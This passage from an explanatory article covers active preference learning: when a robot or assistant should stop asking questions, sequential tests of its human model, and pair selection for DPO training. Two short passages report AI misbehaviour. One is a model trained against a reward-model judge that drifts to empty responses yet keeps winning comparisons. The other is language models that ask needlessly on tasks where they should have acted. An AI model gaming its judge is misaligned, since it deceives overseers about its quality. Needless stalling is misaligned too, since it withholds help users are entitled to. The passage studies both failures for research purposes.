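The robot that never asked about the laptop would pass such a check almost immediately. After one "smooth" answer to question A, it predicts the smooth path for every A and every B, and the next two "smooth" answers don't change any of those predictions. In the home where three in four situations resemble B, its predictions are right 30% of the time.

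Ishibashi and Hino's own rule can fail in a similar way. They prove an upper limit on how much one more answer can have changed the learner's average error in use, and calculate it from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posteriors before and after that answer. The learner stops when this limit has fallen to a chosen fraction of its initial value. An earlier version, in *Stopping criterion for active learning based on deterministic generalization bounds* (Ishibashi and Hino, 2020), uses a statistical test on the sequence of limits instead of a threshold. Both versions limit only how much the error changes, not how large it is. In the robot example, an answer to question C, whose paths differ only in their distance from the laptop, would leave the posterior unchanged, so the calculated limit would be zero. Under the 2021 rule, the learner would then stop, even though question C could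 expose the mistake.

Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021) compared 13 stopping rules on nine classification datasets. Only six rules stopped in every test with the study's main type of classifier. Some stopped while accuracy was still rising fast, and others long after it had levelled off. Stopping once predictions were stable worked best when labels and mistakes had comparable costs, although with neural networks this rule failed to stop on one dataset. These tasks involved thousands of possible examples and labels collected ten at a time, so the ranking may not carry over to one person answering 20 questions.

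*Held-out answers* measure what the designer wants to know, but many are needed. If the robot correctly predicts 90% of answers to randomly chosen questions, the designer needs about 140 of them to estimate that figure to within five percentage points. Reusing the answers to selected questions avoids asking more, but it is misleading. Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, found that cross-validation strongly underestimated a classifier's accuracy when the labelled examples lay near the decision boundary, and tended to overestimate it when they lay far away. They tried several other estimates that need no additional labels, but none was reliable, even on a simple problem with two classes.

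### The stopping theorem

Information gain has its own stopping rule, which comes from the same 2019 paper that introduced the criterion for preference questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question Q a cost c(Q), which can reflect the time it takes to answer, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard it is to interpret. Their theorem states that the robot should stop if and only if

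max over Q of [gain(Q) − c(Q)] < 0

In other words, it should stop when even the best remaining question costs more than the information it promises.

The proof considers any list of k further questions. Because the answers are independent once the reward is known, an earlier answer can on average only reduce what a later question on the list adds. The whole list therefore gains at most the sum of what each question would gain if the robot asked it now. None of those questions has a higher net value now than the best one, so

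net value of the list ≤ k · max over Q of [gain(Q) − c(Q)]

If the right-hand side is negative, the list is not worth asking. If a question's benefit is at least as great as the burden of asking it, asking it does no harm on average.

To use the rule, a designer has to express the owner's time in bits. Bıyık and colleagues did this with 100 simulated users. They defined the effort of answering a question as a constant, ε, minus the largest difference between the two options in any one feature, plus the second-largest, so a question took less effort when its options differed mainly in one feature. For each user, they found the earliest question at which three successive alignment scores lay within 0.02 of one another, and recorded the ε that would have made the best question worth exactly zero at that point. They then averaged the 100 values.

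With this average, the robot stopped questioning 100 new simulated users close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest on all four tasks. Results were similar when every question had the same cost.

The alignment score compares the learned weights with the true ones, so the tuning needs the true reward, which real owners cannot supply. The simulated users also answered by the rule the robot assumed, and the robot used its own model to calculate the information in the final score. The test therefore shows that the stopping rule works when the robot's model of the person is right.

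### Why the proof covers only questions fixed in advance

The proof compares stopping with asking a fixed *list* of questions, but a robot that chooses questions adaptively follows a *plan*, in which the next question depends on the last answer. Such a plan can be worth following even when no list is worth asking.

Suppose that 99 owners in 100 want the mug carried in the standard way. Each of the others wants it carried in one of 1,024 unusual ways, all equally common. For simplicity, assume the robot can ask any yes-or-no question and owners always answer correctly. Each question carries a penalty of 0.1 bits.

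The best first question is whether the owner's wish is unusual. Its information gain is h(0.01) = 0.081 bits, less than its cost, so the rule stops the robot before it asks anything. The robot could instead plan to ask this question and, if the wish is unusual, ask ten more that each halve the remaining possibilities.

| | Information (bits) | Cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the wish unusual? | 0.081 | 0.100 |
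| Ten follow-up questions, needed 1% of the time | 0.01 × 10 = 0.100 | 0.01 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.010 |
| Whole plan | 0.181 | 0.110 |

The plan has a net gain of about 0.07 bits. Asking the same 11 questions as a fixed list would still gain 0.181 bits, but the penalty for asking would be 1.1 bits, because the robot would ask every owner the follow-up questions. The proof holds for the fixed list but not for the plan, because a halving question that is nearly worthless now is worth a full bit after a "yes".

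For adaptive questions, the theorem would need diminishing returns along every path of answers. Bıyık and colleagues withdrew their guarantee about greedy questioning because this property was missing, but they kept the stopping theorem and its proof in the same journal article. With adaptive questions, the rule can stop too early, but it never makes the robot continue when stopping would be better by the rule's own measure. The simulated tasks were unlikely to reveal this problem, because they started from a uniform distribution over rewards and had no rare path of answers that left much more to learn.

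The problem with rare owners also arises when there is a small chance that the human model is wrong. A cautious designer might put 1% on the possibility that the owner cares about something missing from the model. Even a perfect check would gain at most 0.081 bits, so the robot skips it if a question must gain more than 0.1 bits to be worth asking. The score leaves out what the robot could learn from later questions if the check showed that the model was wrong. The robot could avoid this by scoring the check together with its follow-up questions, or by counting how much harm a wrong decision would do.

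### Nothing more to learn, or safe to act

The stopping theorem covers whether another question is worth asking, not whether the robot knows enough to act. In the either-or example, a question whose answers are right 60% of the time gains 0.029 bits at even odds. If a question must gain at least 0.1 bits to be worth asking, a robot with the correct model would ask nothing and stop without any idea of what the owner wants. The robot that assumes answers are right 90% of the time would keep asking until one option leads by two answers, when it expects only 0.030 bits from another answer. It stopped at the same lead under the 95% rule.

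Conversely, a robot may be very unsure of the reward and still be able to choose a path, because every candidate reward recommends the same one. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which tests how language models reason about preferences, makes a similar distinction. A model can be confident and choose an action that fails under a possibility it should have allowed for, or it can be uncertain when it can already justify acting.

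Some rules therefore measure the expected cost of a wrong decision. *APRICOT* (2024), a system in which a robot plans tasks with the help of a language model, generates the best plan for each candidate preference. For every plan and every candidate, it then calculates a disadvantage:

disadvantage(plan, w) = reward of the best available plan under w − reward of this plan under w

It stops asking when some plan's expected disadvantage is below a threshold. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's 5% tolerance serves a similar purpose. Telling two nearly equal options apart can take many questions, although choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

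The stakes can change the answer enormously. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues express the total cost as

cost = (1 − accuracy) · cost per mistake · number of predictions + cost per label · number of labels

In their mammogram example, a label costs $13.60, a mistake costs $10,742, and the model makes 336,000 predictions, so one percentage point of accuracy is worth about 2.7 million labels. In their advertising example, with $1 labels, $20 mistakes and 2,000 predictions, a percentage point is worth 400 labels.

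Even if the robot accounts for how bad a mistake would be, it still relies on its human model to estimate how likely one is. The table uses the either-or question again, with the loss from a mistake measured in questions. The robot picks the lead that minimises the number of questions asked plus the expected loss from a mistake.

| A mistake costs as much as | Lead chosen if the robot assumes 90% | Real total cost | Best lead at the real 60% | Real total cost |
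|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 1 | 5 | 0 or 1 | 5 |
| 100 questions | 2 | 35 | 4 | 30 |
| 1,000 questions | 3 | 237 | 11 | 65 |

The wrong model does no harm when mistakes are minor. When they are serious, making them ten times worse makes the robot wait for only one more answer, because under its model that answer removes nearly all the remaining risk.

### Testing the human model while the answers come in

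Audit questions can show whether to trust the model's probabilities. The earlier audit fixed the number of questions at 20 and raised an alarm if the robot predicted 15 or fewer correctly. Checking the result after every answer, so that the robot can stop as soon as possible, invalidates this test in two ways.

Testing the model after every answer makes false alarms more common. Suppose the model is correct, gives each of its predictions a 90% chance of being right, and is tested at the 5% significance level after every answer. By the twentieth answer, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9%, compared with 4% for a single test at the end. If the testing went on indefinitely, a false alarm would be certain.

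When deciding when to stop, accepting a bad model matters more than rejecting a good one. If the robot tests the model after every answer from the fifth onwards and accepts it the first time it passes, a model that is right only 60% of the time has a 72% chance of being accepted within 20 answers. If the robot tests only once, after the 20th answer, that chance is 5%. A bad model can easily pass after five answers because the test rejects it only if it got at least three wrong.

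*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) addresses this problem for weather forecasts. A forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year may see by midsummer that it is badly biased, but an ordinary test is no longer valid once the data have influenced when to run it. Waiting the full year is also risky, because a later bias in the opposite direction may cancel the first.

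Their solution uses e-values. An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the model is correct, so a large value is evidence against the model. For audit questions, the designer picks an alternative in advance, such as "the predictions are right 60% of the time". After each answer, the robot multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by

probability of the result under the alternative / probability of the result under the model

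A correct prediction multiplies the score by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67, and a wrong one by 0.4/0.1 = 4. If the model is right, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 4 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the score *ever* reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The designer can therefore check the score after every answer and reject the model as soon as it reaches 20.

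In the earlier audit, the robot made 12 correct predictions and eight wrong ones. The score would be (2/3)¹² × 4⁸, or about 505, so the model clearly fails.

This freedom makes the running score somewhat less sensitive than the single test. When the model is right 60% of the time, the running score reaches 20 within 20 answers in 87% of cases, while the single test detects the problem in 95%. In 64% of cases, though, the running score has already detected the problem by the tenth answer.

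The robot may have asked too few questions for the score to reach 20, so a score below 20 does not mean the model has passed. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Arnold and colleagues identify as the earliest method of this kind, adds a lower boundary at which the robot accepts the model. If that boundary is 1/20, a model that is right 60% of the time has at most a 5% chance of ever being accepted. Eight correct predictions in a row are enough for acceptance, and a model that is right 90% of the time needs about 13 questions on average.

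Accepting the model only rules out errors about as large as the chosen alternative. A model that is right 80% of the time would pass more often than not. The designer should therefore set the alternative to the smallest error that would matter, though smaller errors take longer to rule out.

The test remains valid if the robot learns from each audit answer before predicting the next, as long as it records each prediction before seeing the answer. Each factor then uses the model's prediction given all earlier answers, so the test accounts for the possibility that one wrong guess about the reward causes several mistakes.

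### A safer stopping rule

A robot that asks selected questions and audit questions side by side can combine these ideas. It stops and acts on its own only when it meets four conditions:

1. **It has asked a minimum number of audit questions.** The designer sets this number from the situations of use before the first question. If a dangerous situation makes up 5% of them, the robot needs 45 random questions for a 90% chance of meeting it at least once. If that is too many, the designer can set aside some questions for that situation.
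2. **Its human model has passed the sequential test.** If the model fails, further selected questions will not repair it. The designer should look for a pattern in the errors, as described earlier.
3. **Its decision stays the same under several human models.** These should include lower reliability, occasional random answers and any missing feature that the designer suspects.
4. **The expected cost of a mistake is low enough under all of those models.** "Low enough" means lower than what it would cost to keep asking, and below any limit that the designer sets for safety.

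Suppose one option in the either-or question leads by two answers, and choosing wrongly is as bad as asking 100 questions. If the robot stops there, its expected loss is equivalent to 1.2 questions if the owner is 90% reliable, 10 if the owner is 75% reliable, and 31 if the owner is 60% reliable. It would choose the same option in all three cases, but it cannot stop while 60% remains plausible. It can keep asking until the lead is large enough for an owner who is 60% reliable, or use the audit to rule out that figure. If the owner is in fact 90% reliable, the audit is much shorter.

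The conditions catch different errors. In the laptop example, varying the assumed reliability would never expose the missing feature, because smoothness stays ahead of speed at every level of reliability above chance, so the decision would be stable but wrong. Random audit questions from the home would expose the missing feature. Suppose the robot keeps its predictions fixed during the audit and tests them against the alternative that the owner's answers are coin tosses. Each "fast" answer to a B question multiplies the score by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and on average the score reaches 20 after about seven questions. An owner who is merely less reliable than assumed produces weaker evidence, and in that case the range of human models gives more protection.

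The robot also needs a limit on the number of questions, and reaching it must not count as meeting the conditions. In Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's simulations, between 30% and 72% of runs under the cautious setting reached the limit without meeting the confidence target. Their system therefore reports why it stopped along with its recommendation. A robot that reaches the limit should act on its own only where the conditions hold.

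None of the papers cited here tests the four conditions together. The audit can account for most of the questions, since a robot that would otherwise ask four may now ask 20 or more. To reduce that number, the robot can also use the random questions that keep the sample representative as audit questions, if it records its predictions first. It can also use earlier owners' answers to estimate how reliably people usually answer questions about these videos, although it cannot learn from them what a new owner cares about.

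### When stopping early is right

Questions use up the owner's time and patience. In one of Bıyık and colleagues' user studies, the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait. At that speed, the 37 questions the correct model needs would take about 28 minutes to generate, not counting the time the owner spends watching videos. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek make a similar point about decision software, where comparing 15 options in every possible pair takes 105 judgments, most of which do little to identify the best option.

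Tired people may also answer less carefully, and the number of questions needed rises steeply as reliability approaches 50%. If the owner's answers fell from 60% right to 55%, the lead needed for 95% confidence would rise from eight to 15, and the average number of questions from 37 to about 136. A longer session could then leave the robot worse informed than a short one, especially if it kept assuming that later answers were as reliable as the first few. Audit questions spread over several days would show whether reliability falls during a session, and would interrupt the owner less than a long block at the start.

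The robot has the strongest reason to stop asking when the owner can easily undo a mistake. If it carries the mug along a slightly slow route, the owner can say so, and that correction may teach the robot more than another pair of videos. In the earlier table, guessing is as good as asking when a mistake is no worse than answering ten questions. Spilling coffee into a laptop is harder to undo, but the robot can still end the session early as long as it keeps well away from the laptop or lets the owner carry the mug.

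## Preference questions for language models

Developers of language models use preference questions for two purposes. To train a model that many people will use, they collect thousands of comparisons between responses, and they can use a selection rule to choose which pairs are worth labelling. An assistant already in use can also ask one person a few questions before it responds, much as the robot in the earlier sections learns about one owner. Training usually has a fixed labelling budget, whereas an assistant has to decide after each of the person's replies whether to ask another question.

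### Choosing response pairs for training

A common training method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better of two, and training makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. DPO treats the change in a response's probability since the start of training as its reward:

reward(y) = c · log [P_now(y) / P_start(y)]

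Here y is the response and c is a constant that the developer sets. Suppose c = 1 and training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of the other. The Bradley–Terry rule then gives a probability of 0.8 that the judge will prefer the first. The language model thus also serves as the human model, with the same reward function for everyone who supplies labels.

*Random Is Hard to Beat*, published in April 2026, compares random pairs with pairs selected in two stages. The first stage keeps the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, measured by the average of −log P over the sampled responses. The second stage picks the pairs from those prompts with the largest difference in reward.

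These are the pairs whose labels the model predicts most confidently. If the model gives one answer a 99% chance of being preferred, it should expect the label to provide at most 0.08 bits of information on average. DPO adjusts the model in proportion to the probability it had given to the opposite label, so the pair has a large effect if the judge disagrees with the model and almost none otherwise. The rule therefore helps mainly when the model is often confidently wrong.

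The experiments used 10,000 examples each for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, and four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Both methods had the same labelling budget and 625 training steps, and each result is an average over three runs. The judges, which answered the questions in place of people, were three reward models (DeBERTa, a weak one; Skywork, a strong one; and Beaver, which specialises in safety) and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. The experiments measured success by the win rate, the share of cases in which the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. The table shows in how many combinations of judge, model and dataset each method had the higher average win rate.

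| Judge | Combinations | Random pairs higher | Selected pairs higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. With the GPT-5 judges, random pairs led by 3 to 19 percentage points. On general instruction following, these judges preferred the model trained on selected pairs to the starting model 49% to 52% of the time, compared with 53% to 58% for random pairs. The selection rule also increased the time for one round of choosing pairs and updating the model from 9 seconds to 181 seconds.

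A high win rate did not always mean a better model. When Gemma-2B trained with Beaver as the judge, its responses averaged 206 characters at the start. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%.

Selection prevented some failures of this kind. With DeBERTa judging harmlessness, Gemma's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by an average of 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 with selected ones. The paper suggests that selection may stabilise fragile training. But when DeBERTa judged Llama-3.2-3B on instruction following, accuracy fell by 9.4 points with selected pairs and rose by 1.1 with random ones.

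### Why selection gained so little

According to the paper, random pairs teach pretrained models enough because these models need only light steering and already generate varied, relevant responses. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary the amount of pretraining or the variety of the candidate responses. They also tested only one selection rule, and no model had more than 7 billion parameters.

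The choice of rule could matter a great deal. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour nearly the opposite kind of pair. For each pair they calculate a confidence interval for the difference in reward, and then score the pair by

score = half-width of the interval − |estimated difference|

The score is positive only while the interval includes zero, which is when the labels so far aren't enough to determine which response people prefer. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the pair needs no more labels, even if the interval is wide.

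Zhao and Jun show the advantage in a case where each pair reveals something different about the reward. Suppose that 99 pairs have a reward difference of 1 and one has a difference of 0.1. A rule that uses only the width of the intervals chooses all the pairs about equally often until the hardest one is settled. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this takes about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels, while their rule needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200 because it stops choosing the easy pairs early.

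The theory assumes that the human model is correct, but Zhao and Jun also tested their rule on recorded human choices from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations. They used Gemma 2 to convert each response into a fixed set of numbers, and the learner fitted only a linear reward to those numbers. Across 50 random splits of the data, rewards learned from the questions their rule selected predicted unused human choices better than rewards learned using random selection or four other methods.

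They then used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and scored the picks with two reward models. On average, picks based on the new rule scored higher than those based on any alternative, though some of the confidence intervals included no difference.

People are unlikely to follow a linear reward exactly, so this result suggests that active selection can beat random selection even when the human model is somewhat wrong. Zhao and Jun didn't measure how wrong the model was, and the test pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs. Also, once the interval for a pair excludes zero, the learner asks about other pairs instead, even if the linear reward ranks the wrong response higher.

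Their simulations show that selection can also fail when the simulated answers follow the assumed human model. Of the 100 pairs they created, 40 were nearly tied and gave information about much the same part of the reward. A common method, which always selects the pair it estimates is closest to a tie, kept choosing from those 40. It learned too little about the other pairs and did much worse than random selection.

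*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains, but it changes more than how questions are selected. The method trains models on mathematics and physics problems. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the method prefers the most common final answer to the rarest. The assumption that the more common answer is better replaces the model of the person. When the attempts disagree, the method sends the pair to a labeller, which in the experiments was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers. It trains the model on most of the other pairs without checking them, and has the model write new problems similar to those it has solved.

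The table shows the percentage of test problems that Llama3-8B solved after four rounds with 300 labels each.

| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) | WebInstruct (physics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Random pairs | 34.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| Best of three earlier selection rules | 39.4 | 13.1 | 14.9 |
| CoAct's selection only | 36.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
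| Full CoAct | 43.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

Selection alone accounts for 1.8 points of CoAct's 9.0-point lead over random pairs on GSM8K, none of its lead on MATH, and 3.9 points of its 6.4-point lead on WebInstruct. The rest comes from the unchecked pairs and the new problems. On its own, CoAct's selection did worse than the best earlier rule on all three tests.

Xu and colleagues conclude that selection matters less when the starting model is strong. On GSM8K, the best and worst methods differed by 9.0 points for Llama3-8B but only 1.3 for Qwen3-4B, the stronger model. However, Qwen solved 88% of the GSM8K problems before training, so it may only have had little room to improve. On the other two tests, the gap was larger for Qwen than for Llama (5.6 points against 3.4 on MATH, and 9.8 against 6.4 on WebInstruct).

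CoAct also requests labels for some confident predictions. Among the problems where most attempts agree, it picks those least like the problems the labeller has already confirmed. On GSM8K, the labeller rejected 83% of the pairs picked this way in the final round. Information gain would rarely choose such pairs. Like audit questions, they can reveal confident mistakes, but they can't measure the overall error rate because CoAct doesn't draw them at random.

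None of these studies tests whether a wrong model of how judges answer explains the weak gains in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Its results varied with the judge, but nobody measured how far each judge departed from the Bradley–Terry rule, and the judges differed in many other ways. The choice of pairs, the variety of the candidates and the quality of the judges could also explain the weak gains.

### Choosing questions for one user

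An assistant that questions one person can also use other people's answers. *VISTA*, published in October 2026, learns from survey data how people's answers to different questions are related. It describes each person by 32 numbers and keeps a probability distribution over them, which it updates after every answer. The human model consists of these numbers and the formulas that convert them into answer probabilities. The formulas are fitted to other respondents' answers. A separate network uses the numbers to steer Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards the answers the person would give.

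VISTA values a question by what the answer would reveal about the person's answers to other questions:

predictive gain(Q) = average over target questions T of [H(answer to T) − E[H(answer to T | answer to Q)]]

A question about the importance of religion scores well if the answer helps predict views on ethics and immigration. A question that predicts nothing else scores zero, even if the model cannot predict the person's answer to it. This scoring avoids wasted questions, but it relies on patterns in other people's answers. If this person combines religious belief with unusual views on immigration, VISTA may treat the immigration questions as settled and never ask them.

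It stops when

highest remaining gain < ε · highest gain before the first question

The researchers chose the fraction ε using a separate group of respondents. Dividing by the initial gain cancels any error that inflates all the scores by the same factor. But like other information thresholds, the rule stops too early if the model becomes overconfident after a few answers.

The main test used World Values Survey respondents from the United States and Britain, 3,956 for training and 848 others for testing. In the table, a gain of 100% means VISTA predicted a person's other answers as well as it would have with the whole questionnaire. The standard adaptive test places people on a single scale and normally stops when its estimate is precise enough.

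| | World Values Survey | PrimeX |
|---|---|---|
| Questions available | 131 | 33 |
| Questions VISTA asked | 8.1 | about 8 |
| Share of the full gain | 93.5% | 62.5% |
| Questions the standard adaptive test asked | 6.7 | about 10 |
| Share of the full gain | 31.2% | 58.3% |

On the World Values Survey, VISTA achieved 43.5% of the gain after one question and 70.1% after two. Asking ten questions instead of stopping early improved accuracy by 0.32 percentage points, which was not significant. On PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, the difference between the two methods was not significant either.

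The gain is small even when VISTA has all of a person's available answers. In a separate test of this case on the World Values Survey, the steered model correctly predicted 64.9% of the person's other answers, compared with 63.3% when it used an average profile. On questions that divided the population, the figures were 55.5% and 51.9%.

PrimeX was meant to test VISTA on a different population and questionnaire, but its 858 respondents were Americans, and VISTA had already been trained on Americans from the World Values Survey. The researchers left the part of VISTA that describes people unchanged but trained the steering network on other PrimeX respondents. The test shows that the description carries over to new questions, but it doesn't show that the whole system works for people unlike those in its training data.

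The results for minority views better show how well VISTA works for unusual people. When a person's answer differed from the most common one, the steered model predicted it correctly 41% of the time on the World Values Survey and 24% on PrimeX. Personalising raised these figures by 6 and 11 points, but on PrimeX it also lowered accuracy on majority views by almost 4 points. These results use each person's full set of available answers, so they don't show how well VISTA does for people with minority views when it stops after eight questions. Its developers leave to future work the idea of asking more questions of people the model represents poorly.

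### When to ask and when to act

An assistant often has to decide whether to ask anything at all. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this with a simple model in which each person has n yes-or-no preferences. People belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each preference has a probability p of departing from the group's. The assistant asks about k preferences and guesses the rest. If it makes B wrong guesses, the person's benefit is

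U = n − k − B

so answering a question costs as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose there are ten preferences, 70% of people belong to the larger group, and p is 0.1. Without asking, the assistant guesses that everyone belongs to the larger group. If it asks one question, its best guess is the group that the answer suggests.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 9.0 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
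| One question | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The question helps the smaller group a lot and hurts the larger group a little. Asking two or more questions would give a lower average than asking one.

Park and colleagues assume that the assistant knows the group sizes. If the assistant wrongly puts the larger group at 95% of people, it expects an average benefit of 8.6 without asking and 7.7 with one question. It therefore asks nothing, so people in the smaller group keep a benefit of 1.0 and never give the answers that would show the mistake.

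An assistant can make the opposite mistake and ask when it doesn't need to. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* tests language models on tasks such as choosing an apartment for a group. The model should act if every preference the group might have leads to the same choice, suggest relaxing one of the requirements if no apartment meets them all, and otherwise ask. To determine the right response, a program solves each task exactly.

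The main test had 4,320 tasks, and acting was right in half of them. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted, so its error rate was 14% on those tasks and less than 1% on the rest. Claude-5-Sonnet made 551 errors, 468 of them on tasks where it should have acted.

Clearer instructions reduced the errors. On half of these tasks, the researchers specified exactly what a response had to contain and asked for supporting evidence, such as the best choice under each possible preference. Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 97.6% and Claude's from 85.7% to 94.2%. In a separate comparison, reminding the models that they could ask a question or suggest a change made little difference once the instructions were explicit.

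In the preference tasks, the model had to consider only two possible rankings, and the true one was always among them. A deployed assistant has to work out the possibilities itself and may miss the true one.

### How questions change what people notice

One reason to stop early, given in the previous section, was that the owner could correct a mistake. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that asking questions can weaken this safeguard. In the experiment, 180 people worked on everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant made its recommendation, and the others received the recommendation straight away.

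Each task had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the parts. Every participant received one correct recommendation and two that each broke one requirement. For example, the assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install a lock themselves, then recommend one that matched that preference but took two weeks to deliver, when the lock had to be in place within a week.

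| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who answered the questions felt better understood, were more satisfied, and asked for fewer changes to suit their preferences. They also felt less need to double-check the recommendations, although their ratings of trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly from the other group's.

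The effect was strongest in the parts that the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the error was in the remaining part. They named the error in a follow-up request 23% of the time, compared with 37% for errors in the remaining part. Overall, the questions didn't significantly change how often participants named errors.

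Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel that the matter is settled. But participants had also already thought about those parts, and the assistant had adapted them to the participants' answers, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The participants also didn't have to live with their choices.

These results suggest that a person's acceptance of a recommendation is only weak evidence that the assistant has understood them. After the questions, participants accepted 76% of correct recommendations and 60% of those with an error in a part they had been asked about. Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that a recommendation is correct, rather than faulty in this way, by only about 1.3 (0.76/0.60). An assistant that assumed people would reject 90% of these faulty recommendations would multiply the odds by 7.6 (0.76/0.10).

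### What an evaluation should include

None of the question-selection studies described in this section combines a random baseline, answerers who differ from the assumed model in a known way, and a learner that decides when to stop.

| Study | Random baseline | Answerers with a known departure | Learner decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Yes | No | No |
| Zhao and Jun | Yes | No | No |
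| Xu and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| *VISTA* | Not among the baselines it describes | No | Yes |

*A random baseline* should use the same number of answers, and the same method of learning from them, as the method being tested. The systems compared with VISTA differ from it in both the questions they choose and how they make predictions, so the comparison can't show how much of VISTA's advantage comes from its questions. Feeding answers to random survey questions into VISTA's own model would separate the effect of the questions from that of the prediction method. An evaluation should also report computing time. An extra three minutes per round may be acceptable when doctors supply the labels, but not when a fast reward model could label more random pairs in the same time.

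Researchers need *answerers who break the assumed model* to find out whether misspecification makes selection less useful. They could start with simulated judges who follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, then have them answer some questions at random or penalise long responses when the learner's reward ignores length, keeping the candidates and the selection rule the same throughout. If selection loses its advantage as the judges depart further from the model, misspecification is a likely cause. If it has no advantage even with judges who follow the rule, something other than misspecification is the cause. For assistants, researchers could leave a whole group of people out of the training data, such as everyone with an unusual combination of views, and test on them.

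Researchers should measure *accuracy at the moment of stopping* with audit questions. An average of eight questions can include people whom the assistant stopped questioning after two, so researchers should report accuracy and confidence separately for early stops and for people with minority views. They should also keep asking random questions after the assistant stops, to see whether the answers would have changed its conclusion. If the assistant relies on users to catch its mistakes, researchers should also plant errors in the parts it asked about and in those it didn't, and count how many people notice.
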